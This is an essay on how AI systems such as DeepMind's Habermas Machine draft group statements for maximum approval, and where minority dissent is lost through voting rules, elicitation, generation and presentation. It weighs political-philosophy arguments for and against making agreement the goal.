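# Dissent and minority positions when AI drafts texts for maximum agreement

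## How an AI drafts a text for approval, and where dissent can be lost

In AI-assisted consensus drafting, people use a language model to write one text that many members of a group will accept as their own. This text, called a group statement, is meant to express the view of the whole group. The model takes in the members' opinions, writes several versions of the statement, estimates how each member would receive each version, and returns the one that scores best. The members then accept, amend or reject it, a step called ratification.

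Members often write their own opinions, but in some systems software supplies the opinions for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for particular people, aiming for the group to reach the same decision it would have reached if those people had taken part themselves. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put a related idea on a public website, where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, joins debates while the user is away, and helps to write and rank the candidate statements. The user can later correct anything the agent wrote.

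Part of the interest in having AI draft texts for approval comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because somebody has to settle which values those are. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, argued that the most powerful systems, including AI, should align the future with "the will of humanity", and that AI could improve the software institutions already use to consult people. An AI could instead infer what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, as in the proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, but then nobody could check the answer. People could also deliberate unaided, which works for a few dozen citizens over a few weekends but gets very expensive beyond that. Drafting for ratification is a middle way in which an AI does the reading and writing and people make the decision. The public seems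 to care about keeping that decision. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, 65.8% of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. Only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by an AI, so some people also doubt the middle way.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the reference point for most of this literature. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

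The machine consists of two language models. One writes candidate group statements. The other is a preference predictor (called a "personalized reward model" in the paper), which uses a member's opinion to estimate how much that member would like a candidate statement. DeepMind trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and the predictor on participants' rankings. The explicit goal was to maximize the group's approval of the text. This is a clear case of an endorsement objective, which is an instruction or training target that favors texts more people will approve.

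A session on one question takes about 15 minutes and goes like this:

1. The members, usually five of them, each spend five minutes writing an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion runs to 65 words.
2. The writing model drafts many candidate statements from those opinions.
3. The predictor estimates how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule counts these predicted ballots. One draft survives. The machine repeats the exercise until it has several survivors.
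4. The members read the survivors, rate them and rank them. The same voting rule, now working on real ballots, picks a winner.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, runs its simulated election again, and the members rank the results.
6. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

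They know that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they never talk to one another. Everything passes through the machine.

Much of the selection happens before a human reads anything, which matters a lot for anyone in a minority. According to Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the system samples 16 drafts for each of four simulated elections and shows members the four winners. Software discards the other 60 drafts based on simulated votes, not votes cast by members. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

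The other feature is the final vote. Members choose between two machine-written drafts, and the published procedure has no option to issue no joint statement. A member who dislikes both drafts can give them the lowest rating, but the group still ends up with a statement. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants may approve or reject. That is the right aim, but a real deployment would have to add the power to reject. The experiments measured how well people liked the texts, which is weaker than ratification.

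### How the votes become one text

Any such system needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning many people's ratings or rankings into one choice. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method for both predicted and real ballots. This method uses everyone's rankings to compare texts two at a time, and a text that beats all the others wins. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the method traces chains of victories between texts and scores each chain by its weakest victory. It then picks the text whose strongest chain to each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest chain back.

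A text that wins all its pairwise contests is guaranteed to be the only Schulze winner, a theorem stated in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). DeepMind chose the method for a different reason, its independence of clones, which means that near-identical candidates do not split the vote. A language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably produce many near-copies. Under a cruder rule, ten similar moderate drafts could divide their support and let an unusual one win.

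The same property can also harm minorities. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100 summaries, 99 of them neutral and one insulting to a minority. If the voters treat the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins, however many neutral drafts there are.

Markus Schulze, who first proposed the method in 1997, writes in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) that a good election method should minimize the number of "overruled" voters. This criterion counts the overruled voters but doesn't consider how much each of them minds.

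DeepMind's earlier system did take account of how much people mind. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted a score u for each of n members and combined the scores with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the unhappiest members get. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average. As α grows, low scores drag the total down more and more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters, a rule usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place.)

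In the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for replacing scores with rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is questionable, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Both are good reasons, but a ranking cannot distinguish a mild preference from a deep objection. The same paper points out that designers can change the rule, for instance to amplify minority voices, so AI drafting does not have to use majority rule.

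### Where a view can drop out

In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority is the group that takes the less popular side of a yes-or-no question. People can also be in a minority because of their reasons, or because they have more at stake than everyone else, and counting yes and no answers will miss them. Both kinds of minority view can be lost at any of six stages: elicitation, generation, prediction, aggregation, revision and presentation.

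Elicitation is the collecting of opinions, and the way a question is framed can decide the answer. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe a parent whose agent asks about a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans toward the ban if asked about children's mental health online, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues also found that modeled opinions, which agents wrote from their stored memory, were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Average similarity within a debate was 0.745 for modeled opinions and 0.649 for those that followed an interview, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. In one debate, 36 of 54 agent-written opinions opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the model's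 default answer seems to have replaced some of what the agent knew about its user.

Dissent can be lost at the generation stage, because if no candidate draft includes the minority's reason, voting on the drafts cannot restore it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine did nothing to keep its drafts diverse except bar exact duplicates. Models may also favor majority views by default. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues which found that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives, and that the order in which the model receives the contributions changes the result.

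Prediction errors can be harder to notice. The follow-up paper compares a bad preference predictor to a confusing ballot paper. If the model is worse at reading people who write in non-standard English, it predicts their ballots wrongly more often, and drafts they would have liked end up among the 60 that nobody sees. Predictions also depend on who is in the training data, and DeepMind's sample underrepresented people over 65. One remedy in the paper is to let participants see and correct the predictions about them. Habermolt has a cruder version of the same weakness. When somebody adds a candidate statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next checks in, so a statement that a user would hate temporarily counts as middling.

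Aggregation is where a majority can simply outvote everyone else, by the arithmetic of the rule.

Revision should help because it lets dissenters object to actual wording, and in the Habermas Machine experiments minority opinions did carry more weight in the revised statements than in the first ones. But it only helps if people use it, and of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome changes nothing. That is plausible, and more users might revise their opinions where the outcome has real consequences. Even in the Habermas Machine, where everybody writes a critique, nothing requires the drafting model to adopt any particular one.

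Dissent can also be lost at the last stage, when the winning text is presented. A statement that begins "We believe" reads the same whether 60 or 100 people out of 100 support it. Approval figures are ambiguous too, because, as Tessler and colleagues note in the original paper, people may endorse a statement as a sort of "settled disagreement", thinking the process was fair while still holding a different view. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects more sharply that high rankings show the machine is good at writing statements people rank highly, but don't show whether anyone has taken in the other side's perspective.

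### Override, dilution and concealment

Dissent can come to grief in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart, because a cure for one can make another worse.

Override means the process chooses the majority's preferred text even though a minority strongly rejects it. The minority knows this has happened and can complain.

Dilution means that a text wins approval by leaving out or softening whatever people disagree about. People may not complain, because the text contains nothing to object to. Low and Duys say that their platform's contest for approval tends toward "bland statements nobody objects to". In the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues warn of a similar result if a designer scales the Habermas Machine up to large groups and optimizes for endorsement, although they found the small-group statements informative.

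Concealment means that a text or its presentation makes agreement look greater than it is. It can accompany either overriding or dilution. A majority text published with its vote count of 60 to 40 overrides the minority but does not conceal the disagreement. Publishing the same text under the heading "our shared view" also conceals it. A diluted text is harder to present honestly, because readers cannot tell what the drafter took out.

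### An invented example

The aggregation rule can decide which of these a minority gets. Suppose 100 people want a statement on lowering the voting age to 16, which 60 favor and 40 oppose. They have three drafts. Text A calls for the change outright. Text B says that young people's voices matter and that any reform needs care. Text C reports the 60–40 split and gives each side's reasons. The ratings below are made up and are out of 7.

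| Text | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp majority text | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 1.5 |
| B: vague text | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.12 | 5.0 |
| C: report of the split | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.84 | 4.8 |

Averaging selects B, as do the rule that uses only the lowest rating and every setting of α in between. These rules can easily give the same result, which may partly explain why Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement when they tried different settings with real participants.

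Pairwise voting picks A. The sixty rank A above both B and C, so A wins each contest by 60 to 40, and a text that wins all its contests is the Schulze winner. The forty could raise their rating of A from 1.5 to 4.8 without changing the result, because their ranking would stay the same. By Schulze's headcount, A is also the considerate choice, because picking A over B overrules 40 people and picking B over A overrules 60. In rating points, however, the minority loses more than the majority gains. Moving from B to A gives each person in the majority a text they rate 1.3 points higher, 78 points in total, and each person in the minority a text they rate 3.5 points lower, 140 points in total.

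So one rule overrides the forty, and the others dilute their position. Text C, the only one that would show an outsider that the group is divided, wins under none of the rules, because every member likes B slightly better than C and all of these rules respect a unanimous preference. A minority veto would eliminate A, but it would not rank C above B. A group that wants its disagreement on record may therefore have to require a report of it as a separate output, because a report that competes with the other texts can lose to a vaguer one every time.

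These results depend on the assumed ratings, and fairly small changes would change them. With 73 people in the majority instead of 60, averaging would switch to A. If 11 of the original 60 came to prefer B to A, Schulze would switch to B. If the 40 cared enough about seeing their objection in print to rate C at 5.7, averaging would choose C, although Schulze would still choose A and the lowest-rating rule would still choose B.

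## The case for drafting toward the widest agreement

The main argument for seeking agreement is that groups have to act together. Tessler and colleagues begin the original Habermas Machine paper by granting that a variety of legitimate viewpoints enriches society, then call agreement a prerequisite for collective action. On this view, a text that most members can live with is worth having even if it is nobody's favorite, because without it the group may do nothing.

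Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, trace an older argument about freedom to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that people can obey a collective decision and remain free if it contains only what everyone in the group wants. They quote a modern version from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, for whom outcomes are legitimate only if they "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". People who lose a vote may doubt that the result meets this standard, so a text has a stronger claim to legitimacy if they accept it too.

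Producing such a text by ordinary means is slow. In their follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over whether the old rules were fair to the elderly and to people in urgent need. They took 20 years to settle on a ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

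Formal public deliberation usually involves few people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, put the typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. Even well-funded deliberative polls, which survey people before and after structured discussion, reach only a few hundred, because they need trained facilitators, careful sampling and venues. Public hearings are open to more people but favor those with spare time and confidence.

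The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators in DeepMind's experiments needed several minutes. The difference hardly matters with five opinions, but Tessler and colleagues think the task would be impossible for a human with a thousand. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level.

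This is still a projection, since the experiments used groups of at most five, and the follow-up warns that large groups may get bland texts. The table scheme could also erase minority views. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unpopular view and the organizers spread them evenly, each sits with nine people who disagree. A drafter that drops lone objections would then lose the view at every table.

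The last practical argument is that people can inspect how views are combined. When a chair sums up a meeting, nobody can check how much weight each speaker received. The Habermas Machine counts every predicted ballot once, under a known rule, so anyone with the ballots could repeat the count or see what a different rule would have chosen. Tessler and colleagues call this step a "transparent lever". But only the counting is transparent, and they concede that the opacity of the language models can undermine the legitimacy of the result.

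Joshua Cohen, himself a skeptic, responded to the original study with Henrik Kugelberg in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a research group's summary of the letter, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. An AI drafter has an advantage over a chair here only if its operator publishes the drafts, the predicted ballots and the rule.

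### The comparison with human mediators

The evidence that a machine can do a mediator's job comes from one experiment in the original paper. Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator. The mediator and the machine each wrote a group statement for the other five, who preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also rated the machine's statements higher for quality and agreed with them more strongly.

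This is a modest win over amateurs. The mediators were ordinary participants, though DeepMind taught them how to write an effective group statement and promised a generous bonus for each one that the group preferred. There was no critique round with the human mediators, so the experiment compared only first drafts. It did not test the machine against a professional who can question people and revise.

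Both of the machine's components were fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that was already small and dated when the paper came out. Today's models would probably write better statements, but a bigger model may not be enough, because the fine-tuned Chinchilla system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer model that was only prompted. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues attributed this mainly to training the preference predictor on real people's rankings.

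Length could explain some of the gap, since the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, and participants tended to like longer statements. But the machine's statements still received higher endorsement when the analysis controlled for length.

A separate panel of 155 outsiders judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's perspective than those written by motivated amateurs. The panel also judged them less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which supports the claim that a machine is more impartial than a human chair. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarized the opinions fairly. So on the measures that matter most to dissenters, this experiment gives no reason to prefer either the machine or the amateurs.

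### What "common ground" means

In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues define the machine's aim as something looser than shared belief. They borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them. Two people planning how schools should prepare for votes at 16 can both take the lower voting age as given, even if one of them thinks it is a mistake.

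A statement of common ground may take the form "We believe A, B and C". It may also record that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y, which sets the agenda for the next discussion. On this reading, seeking agreement need not erase dissent. In the invented voting-age example, all 100 people could keep their views and still accept a sentence stating that 60 of them want the change, 40 do not, and everyone wants a decision before the next election.

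The outputs are meant only as proposals, so a dissenter who thinks a text misrepresents the disagreement should be able to reject it. Tessler and colleagues write that AI should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

That is a good answer to the charge that agreement-seekers want to stamp out disagreement, but the original experiments measured something narrower. To record endorsement, the researchers asked people "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is a question about belief, not acceptance for the sake of discussion. Participants also ranked the statements by how far they agreed with them, and DeepMind used such rankings to train the predictor. Although the definition allows a text to record dissent, that training doesn't require it or give a draft extra credit for reporting a disagreement honestly.

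### Agreement that leaves disagreement in place

Political philosophers have several accounts of how people can agree while remaining divided. In the simplest, they agree on what to do without settling why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Suppose three people want the law to protect endangered species. One thinks humans have duties to nature, another thinks the species keep ecosystems stable, and the third hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling who is right.

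Sunstein thinks judges do this all the time. They have many cases and little time, and they have to go on working together. He also sees it as a form of respect, because a court that decides a case on narrow grounds doesn't have to attack anybody's deepest commitments. A drafting system could do the same by proposing a specific measure with a modest rationale.

John Rawls hoped for agreement on something more basic, the principles of justice behind a society's main institutions. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and moral philosophies endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that suits each side for now and may collapse when the balance of power shifts.

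Dryzek and Niemeyer take an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Some Christians support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own faith. Followers of Immanuel Kant support it because they prize autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they value the free interplay of ideas. Dryzek and Niemeyer object that all of these people are already liberals of some kind. Even among them, Waldron expects the different reasons to lead to different kinds of toleration, and so to different recommendations just when a hard dispute arises.

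Dryzek and Niemeyer's own proposal is meta-consensus, which is agreement about the dispute and not about its answer. The parties may recognize each other's values as legitimate, accept that each other's factual beliefs are credible, or agree on what the real options are. (Tessler and colleagues use the same word for accepting an outcome because the process was fair, which is a different thing.)

Their hardest case is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado. The 60 to 70 people who met to advise the state government included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on until the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, but for the fundamentalists it was entirely a moral issue. Neither side converted the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a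 range of moral perspectives". They then agreed on measures that included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the fundamentalists still disliked.

This is probably the best example for people who want to draft toward agreement, because the group was very deeply divided and still produced usable advice. It is weaker evidence for using a machine to do so, because the Colorado group had a human mediator and the two sides had to face each other in a long series of monthly, then weekly, meetings. Habermas Machine participants spend about 15 minutes on a question and never meet. Tessler has called the method "minimally deliberative", according to *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), The GovLab's report on a talk by two of the machine's designers.

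### Policies and lasting statements of values

These arguments work better for a policy compromise than for a statement of values meant to last, mainly because unsettled reasons matter less after a compromise. Once a law protects a particular species, its three supporters can go on disagreeing about why. But the reasons behind a general principle affect how people apply it to new cases. As Sunstein points out, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action.

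Someone then has to decide what the principle requires, and Sunstein notes that this is often someone who was not party to the agreement. Legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible", for instance, and leave an agency to decide what that means. If a jointly drafted statement of values is supposed to guide an AI system, the developer or the system itself would have to interpret it. A minority could approve the wording in good faith and later find that the interpreters had read it the majority's way.

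High approval is also less informative for statements of values than for policies. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research finding that people largely accept the same basic values in the abstract and differ mainly in how they rank them. A text that lists values without ranking them could therefore win nearly everyone's approval while settling very little. Avoiding the ranking is harder in a policy, which must eventually decide a concrete question such as whether to close a road.

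Agreement on a policy can be fragile too. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) studied a jury of 12 citizens who spent four days considering the future of a rough road through an Australian rainforest. At the start, only two jurors ranked closing the road first. Those who wanted to keep it open had quite different reasons. Some doubted the evidence of environmental harm, while others feared for the coral reef below and hoped that a better road surface would reduce the runoff. During the jury, participants came to doubt the claims about reef damage and about the road's value for local access. By the end, seven jurors wanted to close it.

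Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that agreement without shared reasons is vulnerable when the facts or the framing change. According to the 2006 article, practicing mediators think such agreements do last. A single jury of 12 isn't enough evidence to decide between these views. But a group can reopen a policy fairly easily when the reasons for it no longer hold, while a founding statement is usually much harder to reopen.

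The need to act applies only partly to statements of values. A budget has a deadline, but a group that cannot agree on its values can often wait or publish two statements. Constitutions are an important exception. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, as crucial to making a constitution. Groups that need a founding text may have to accept abstract wording, which makes it very important who interprets the text and how people can amend it.

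Speed matters less when a text has to last for decades. Counting participants equally is as fair for values as for policies, but it leaves out people who come later, whom a lasting text also affects. Accepting a proposition for the purposes of a discussion applies least well to such a text, because the text remains after the discussion ends. Someone who reads "we believe" ten years later will take it as a report of what people believed.

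Meta-consensus represents dissenters better, because a statement that rival values are legitimate remains faithful to their position for as long as they hold those values. But the Colorado agreement covered only HIV policy. After the group reached it, a conversation about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to become a heated argument, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

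## The case against making agreement the goal

The Habermas Machine always finishes with a winning draft, whereas the Colorado mediator could leave a question open. Some critics think this is more serious than a missing feature. They say that a process built to produce agreement misunderstands the purpose of political argument, or hides who lost. Equal votes may also be unfair to the people with the most at stake, and sometimes most of the group is wrong.

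### Deliberation that ends without a text

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) examined the values built into the Habermas Machine. His main objection is that its legitimacy depends entirely on its output. If the members finish without an agreed text, the machine has failed, so the design does not allow for discovering that people hold irreconcilable positions. He thinks deliberation can succeed without agreement, for instance by improving the arguments on which people form their opinions, and he believes Habermas thought so too.

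Habermas's late work supports the case against making agreement the goal. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022), he complains that people often misunderstand his claim that political discourse is oriented toward agreement. People who argue in earnest believe they are right, which makes their disputes fiercer, and they learn from one another only because each is free to say no. He judges public debate by the quality of the contributions and calls consensus "in any case unattainable". Elected bodies then decide by majority, and citizens may presume that the result is more or less reasonable, though it could still be wrong. He requires agreement only on the principles of the constitution. Without it, he says, outvoted minorities would have no reason to accept the result, even for the time being.

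Habermas also objected to the machine itself. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) summarizes an article in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in which he argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

This settles less than it may seem to, because Habermas changed his mind. Jezierska (2019) points out in *With Habermas against Habermas* that he had earlier written that laws are legitimate only if all citizens can assent to them. He also held that parties can accept a compromise for different reasons, but must share the same reasons to have a consensus. By that standard, Sunstein's three supporters of the endangered species law have only a compromise. Habermas later came to think that a final consensus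 would make further communication superfluous, and so could not be a sensible goal. DeepMind's one-line version of the theory, that ideal deliberation ends in agreement, is therefore closer to Habermas's earlier view than Palomo Hernández allows. The 2022 remark about unattainable consensus also concerns debate among millions of citizens, who don't make binding decisions together, so it applies less clearly to five people drafting a statement.

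Palomo Hernández overstates his case in places. He writes that the Habermas Machine treats its final text as closed to further debate, but Tessler and colleagues' follow-up paper describes the outputs as proposals that people may reject. His complaint that the designers equate fairness with maximizing total satisfaction fits DeepMind's 2022 system, which combined predicted scores, better than the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings. He acknowledges that he judged published papers, not the tool in use.

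Palomo Hernández's stronger objection is that participants did not set the agenda. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from a list of examples, and the researchers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. The papers don't explain how the researchers decided which to remove. For Habermas, everything in public debate should be open to challenge, including the procedure. A participant who thought the group was discussing the wrong question could write that down but could not change the question. This is easy to fix, and Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the machine on questions it chose itself.

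The core of his criticism still holds. A drafting system needs some way to report that the group did not agree, and its operators should not count that as a failure. Adding "no joint statement" to the final ballot may not be enough, since in the voting-age example the honest report of the split lost to the vague text under every rule. The group might have to decide in advance how much support a text needs before anyone publishes it as a joint view. But this shows only that agreement should not be the sole acceptable result, and people can still look for an agreed text while accepting that they may not reach one.

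### Who prevailed, and who sounds reasonable

A more radical criticism comes from agonism, a school of political theory that treats conflict as a permanent and healthy part of democracy. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that people can share a commitment to liberty and equality and still disagree about what these mean, and that rational discussion cannot resolve the disagreement because values conflict. She also argues that no procedure is neutral. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, she says that people can follow a procedure only if they already share habits and judgments about how to apply it, and these involve values.

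Somebody has to end a discussion by making a choice, and that choice excludes other possibilities. Mouffe calls every consensus the "temporary result of a provisional hegemony", which roughly means that one side has prevailed for now and its view has come to look like common sense. She objects that the language of rational consensus lets people avoid responsibility for what they excluded. She also thinks it is dangerous, because when politics offers no real confrontation between positions, people lose interest or become passionate about issues that democratic institutions cannot manage.

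An AI drafter makes responsibility even easier to avoid. When a chair writes up a meeting unfairly, the losers know whom to blame, but when software selects the text, the majority can attribute the choice to the method. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically. He also asks whether it merely finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved.

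The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders wrote about an earlier stage, when people are still speaking. As Scudder (2015) summarizes their argument, a forum that admits only rational argument favors those who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that use emotional speech or rhetoric. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young notes that many advocates of deliberation also want citizens to set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. This is harder on some people than on others, because someone whose complaint is about how the town treats their own neighborhood would have to leave out the complaint.

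The Habermas Machine removes part of this problem. Participants write in private, so nobody can interrupt them, and a confident speaker gets one ballot like everyone else. But the drafting model then puts every opinion into the same measured prose. If a member writes, "I have buried two friends and you want to wait for more data," the group statement might say that some members would prefer faster action. That is accurate in a way, but a reader wouldn't know how much was at stake for the writer. Young and Sanders wrote long before such systems existed, so their argument is a reason to check for this effect, not evidence that it happens.

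Some evidence of unrecognizable consensus comes from Polis, an online platform used by the Taiwanese government among others. Participants write comments of up to 140 characters and vote on one another's comments, but cannot reply. Software groups participants by their voting patterns and picks out the comments with the most support in each group, which the platform calls consensus comments. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, that his organization gave up on Polis after one experiment because it saw no substantive connection between the statements that supposedly formed the consensus.

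Connor argues that the developers have redefined consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern a computer finds. She expects language models to make this worse by writing generic statements that produce "illusions of consensus". Her evidence is mostly the developers' own talks and papers, along with press coverage, so it can't show how often the illusion occurs. Polis was not using language models when she wrote, although its developers had experimented with them. Still, it is a bad sign that the people who ran the exercise could not recognize the agreement it reported.

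Agonism has problems of its own. Knops (2012) accuses Mouffe of contradicting herself, first by using rational argument to defend the universal claim that universal rational consensus is impossible, and second by relying on agreement about basic political principles. The second objection seems less damaging than he thinks. Mouffe accepts that a pluralist democracy needs some consensus on liberty and equality, which she calls a "conflictual consensus" because people will interpret those principles differently. She rejects the idea that reason could produce a consensus that excludes nobody.

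It is less clear how Mouffe's adversaries would decide anything. She wants them to treat each other as legitimate opponents, and she allows compromises as temporary respites from the conflict, but this doesn't settle which text to publish when 60 people want votes at 16 and 40 don't. Jezierska more practically proposes that people deliberate to understand one another and then vote. A vote produces a clear winner, but in the voting-age example the winner is text A, which the 40 detest. This method keeps the minority's position from being diluted or hidden, but the majority can still override it completely.

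Refusing to settle also favors someone. If the hundred people publish nothing and the law stays as it is, the forty get what they wanted. While Americans argued over new rules for allocating donated kidneys, hospitals still had to use the old ones. Mouffe's own reasoning supports this, because if every decision excludes somebody, so does a decision to leave things alone.

The agonist argument rules out presenting a text as everyone's view when some people lost, and it gives the winners a duty to say that they made a choice. It does not show that groups should never seek agreement, because they can avoid a false claim of unanimity by including the vote count in the text. The argument is stronger against founding statements, which have no end date, so it is hard to distinguish a temporary respite from conflict from a permanent victory for one side.

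### When a few people bear the cost

DeepMind's researchers present equal votes as a sign that the machine is fair. Equal votes are fairer than a chair who listens mainly to friends, but they are much less fair when a few people would bear the burden of a decision that benefits everyone else.

Suppose 100 people are writing a statement on where to put a waste incinerator. The proposed site is next to the homes of five of them, and the other 95 would save a little on their bills. On a seven-point scale, the 95 give a text supporting the site a 5 and a text opposing it a 4. The five neighbors give the same texts a 1 and a 7. The supporting text wins a pairwise vote by 95 to 5, and it also has the higher average rating, 4.80 to 4.15. The scale limits how strongly anyone can object, so the five neighbors can shift the total by only 30 points, however much they stand to lose, while a mild preference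 of one point each among the other 95 shifts it by 95. A rule that picked the text with the highest minimum rating would choose the opposing text.

Habermas wants everyone affected by a decision to take part in it as an equal. This would bring the five neighbors into the discussion but give them no extra weight. And often the people a decision would harm are not present. Zakaras (2010), in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, recalls that John Stuart Mill asked whether Victorian members of Parliament ever saw a question about labor from any point of view but the employers'. He adds that even well-intentioned elites have different worries from the poor. When those people are absent, a preference predictor might forecast every participant's ballot perfectly and still miss the objection that mattered most.

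The obvious remedy is to give more weight to people with more at stake, but this requires measuring the stakes. People who report their own have a reason to exaggerate, which is one reason DeepMind gave for abandoning scores. Financial stakes are easier to check but can be a terrible guide. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The slaveholders' financial stakes were real, but giving them more weight would have been monstrous. Deciding which losses count takes a moral judgment that a voting rule cannot supply.

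The unequal-stakes objection shows that 95% approval is poor evidence that a text is fair to the other 5%, but it has little force where the stakes are low or evenly spread. For instance, one of the example questions behind DeepMind's experiments was whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and nobody needs special protection from a joint statement on that question. If anything, the objection is a reason to seek more agreement, specifically from the people who would bear the cost.

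### When most people are wrong

All the arguments so far concern fairness to dissenters. Dissent also matters to everyone else, because the dissenters may be right.

Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, he wrote, and people who silence it assume they cannot be mistaken. More often, the popular and unpopular opinions contain different parts of the truth. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

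Mill was attacking censorship and social pressure. Leaving an objection out of a joint statement is much milder, since the dissenter can publish it elsewhere. But his last point applies quite directly to a text that people will consult years later, when they can read its conclusion but have no record of the arguments against it.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argued that present-day society is probably committing some serious wrong without knowing it. Most past societies did so while their members generally thought they were behaving well, and it would be surprising if ours were the exception. He also argued that a society can go wrong in many ways. If ten current practices each had an independent 5% chance of being gravely wrong, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them was. Williams concluded that societies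 should urgently search for their moral mistakes and stay flexible enough to change quickly when they find one.

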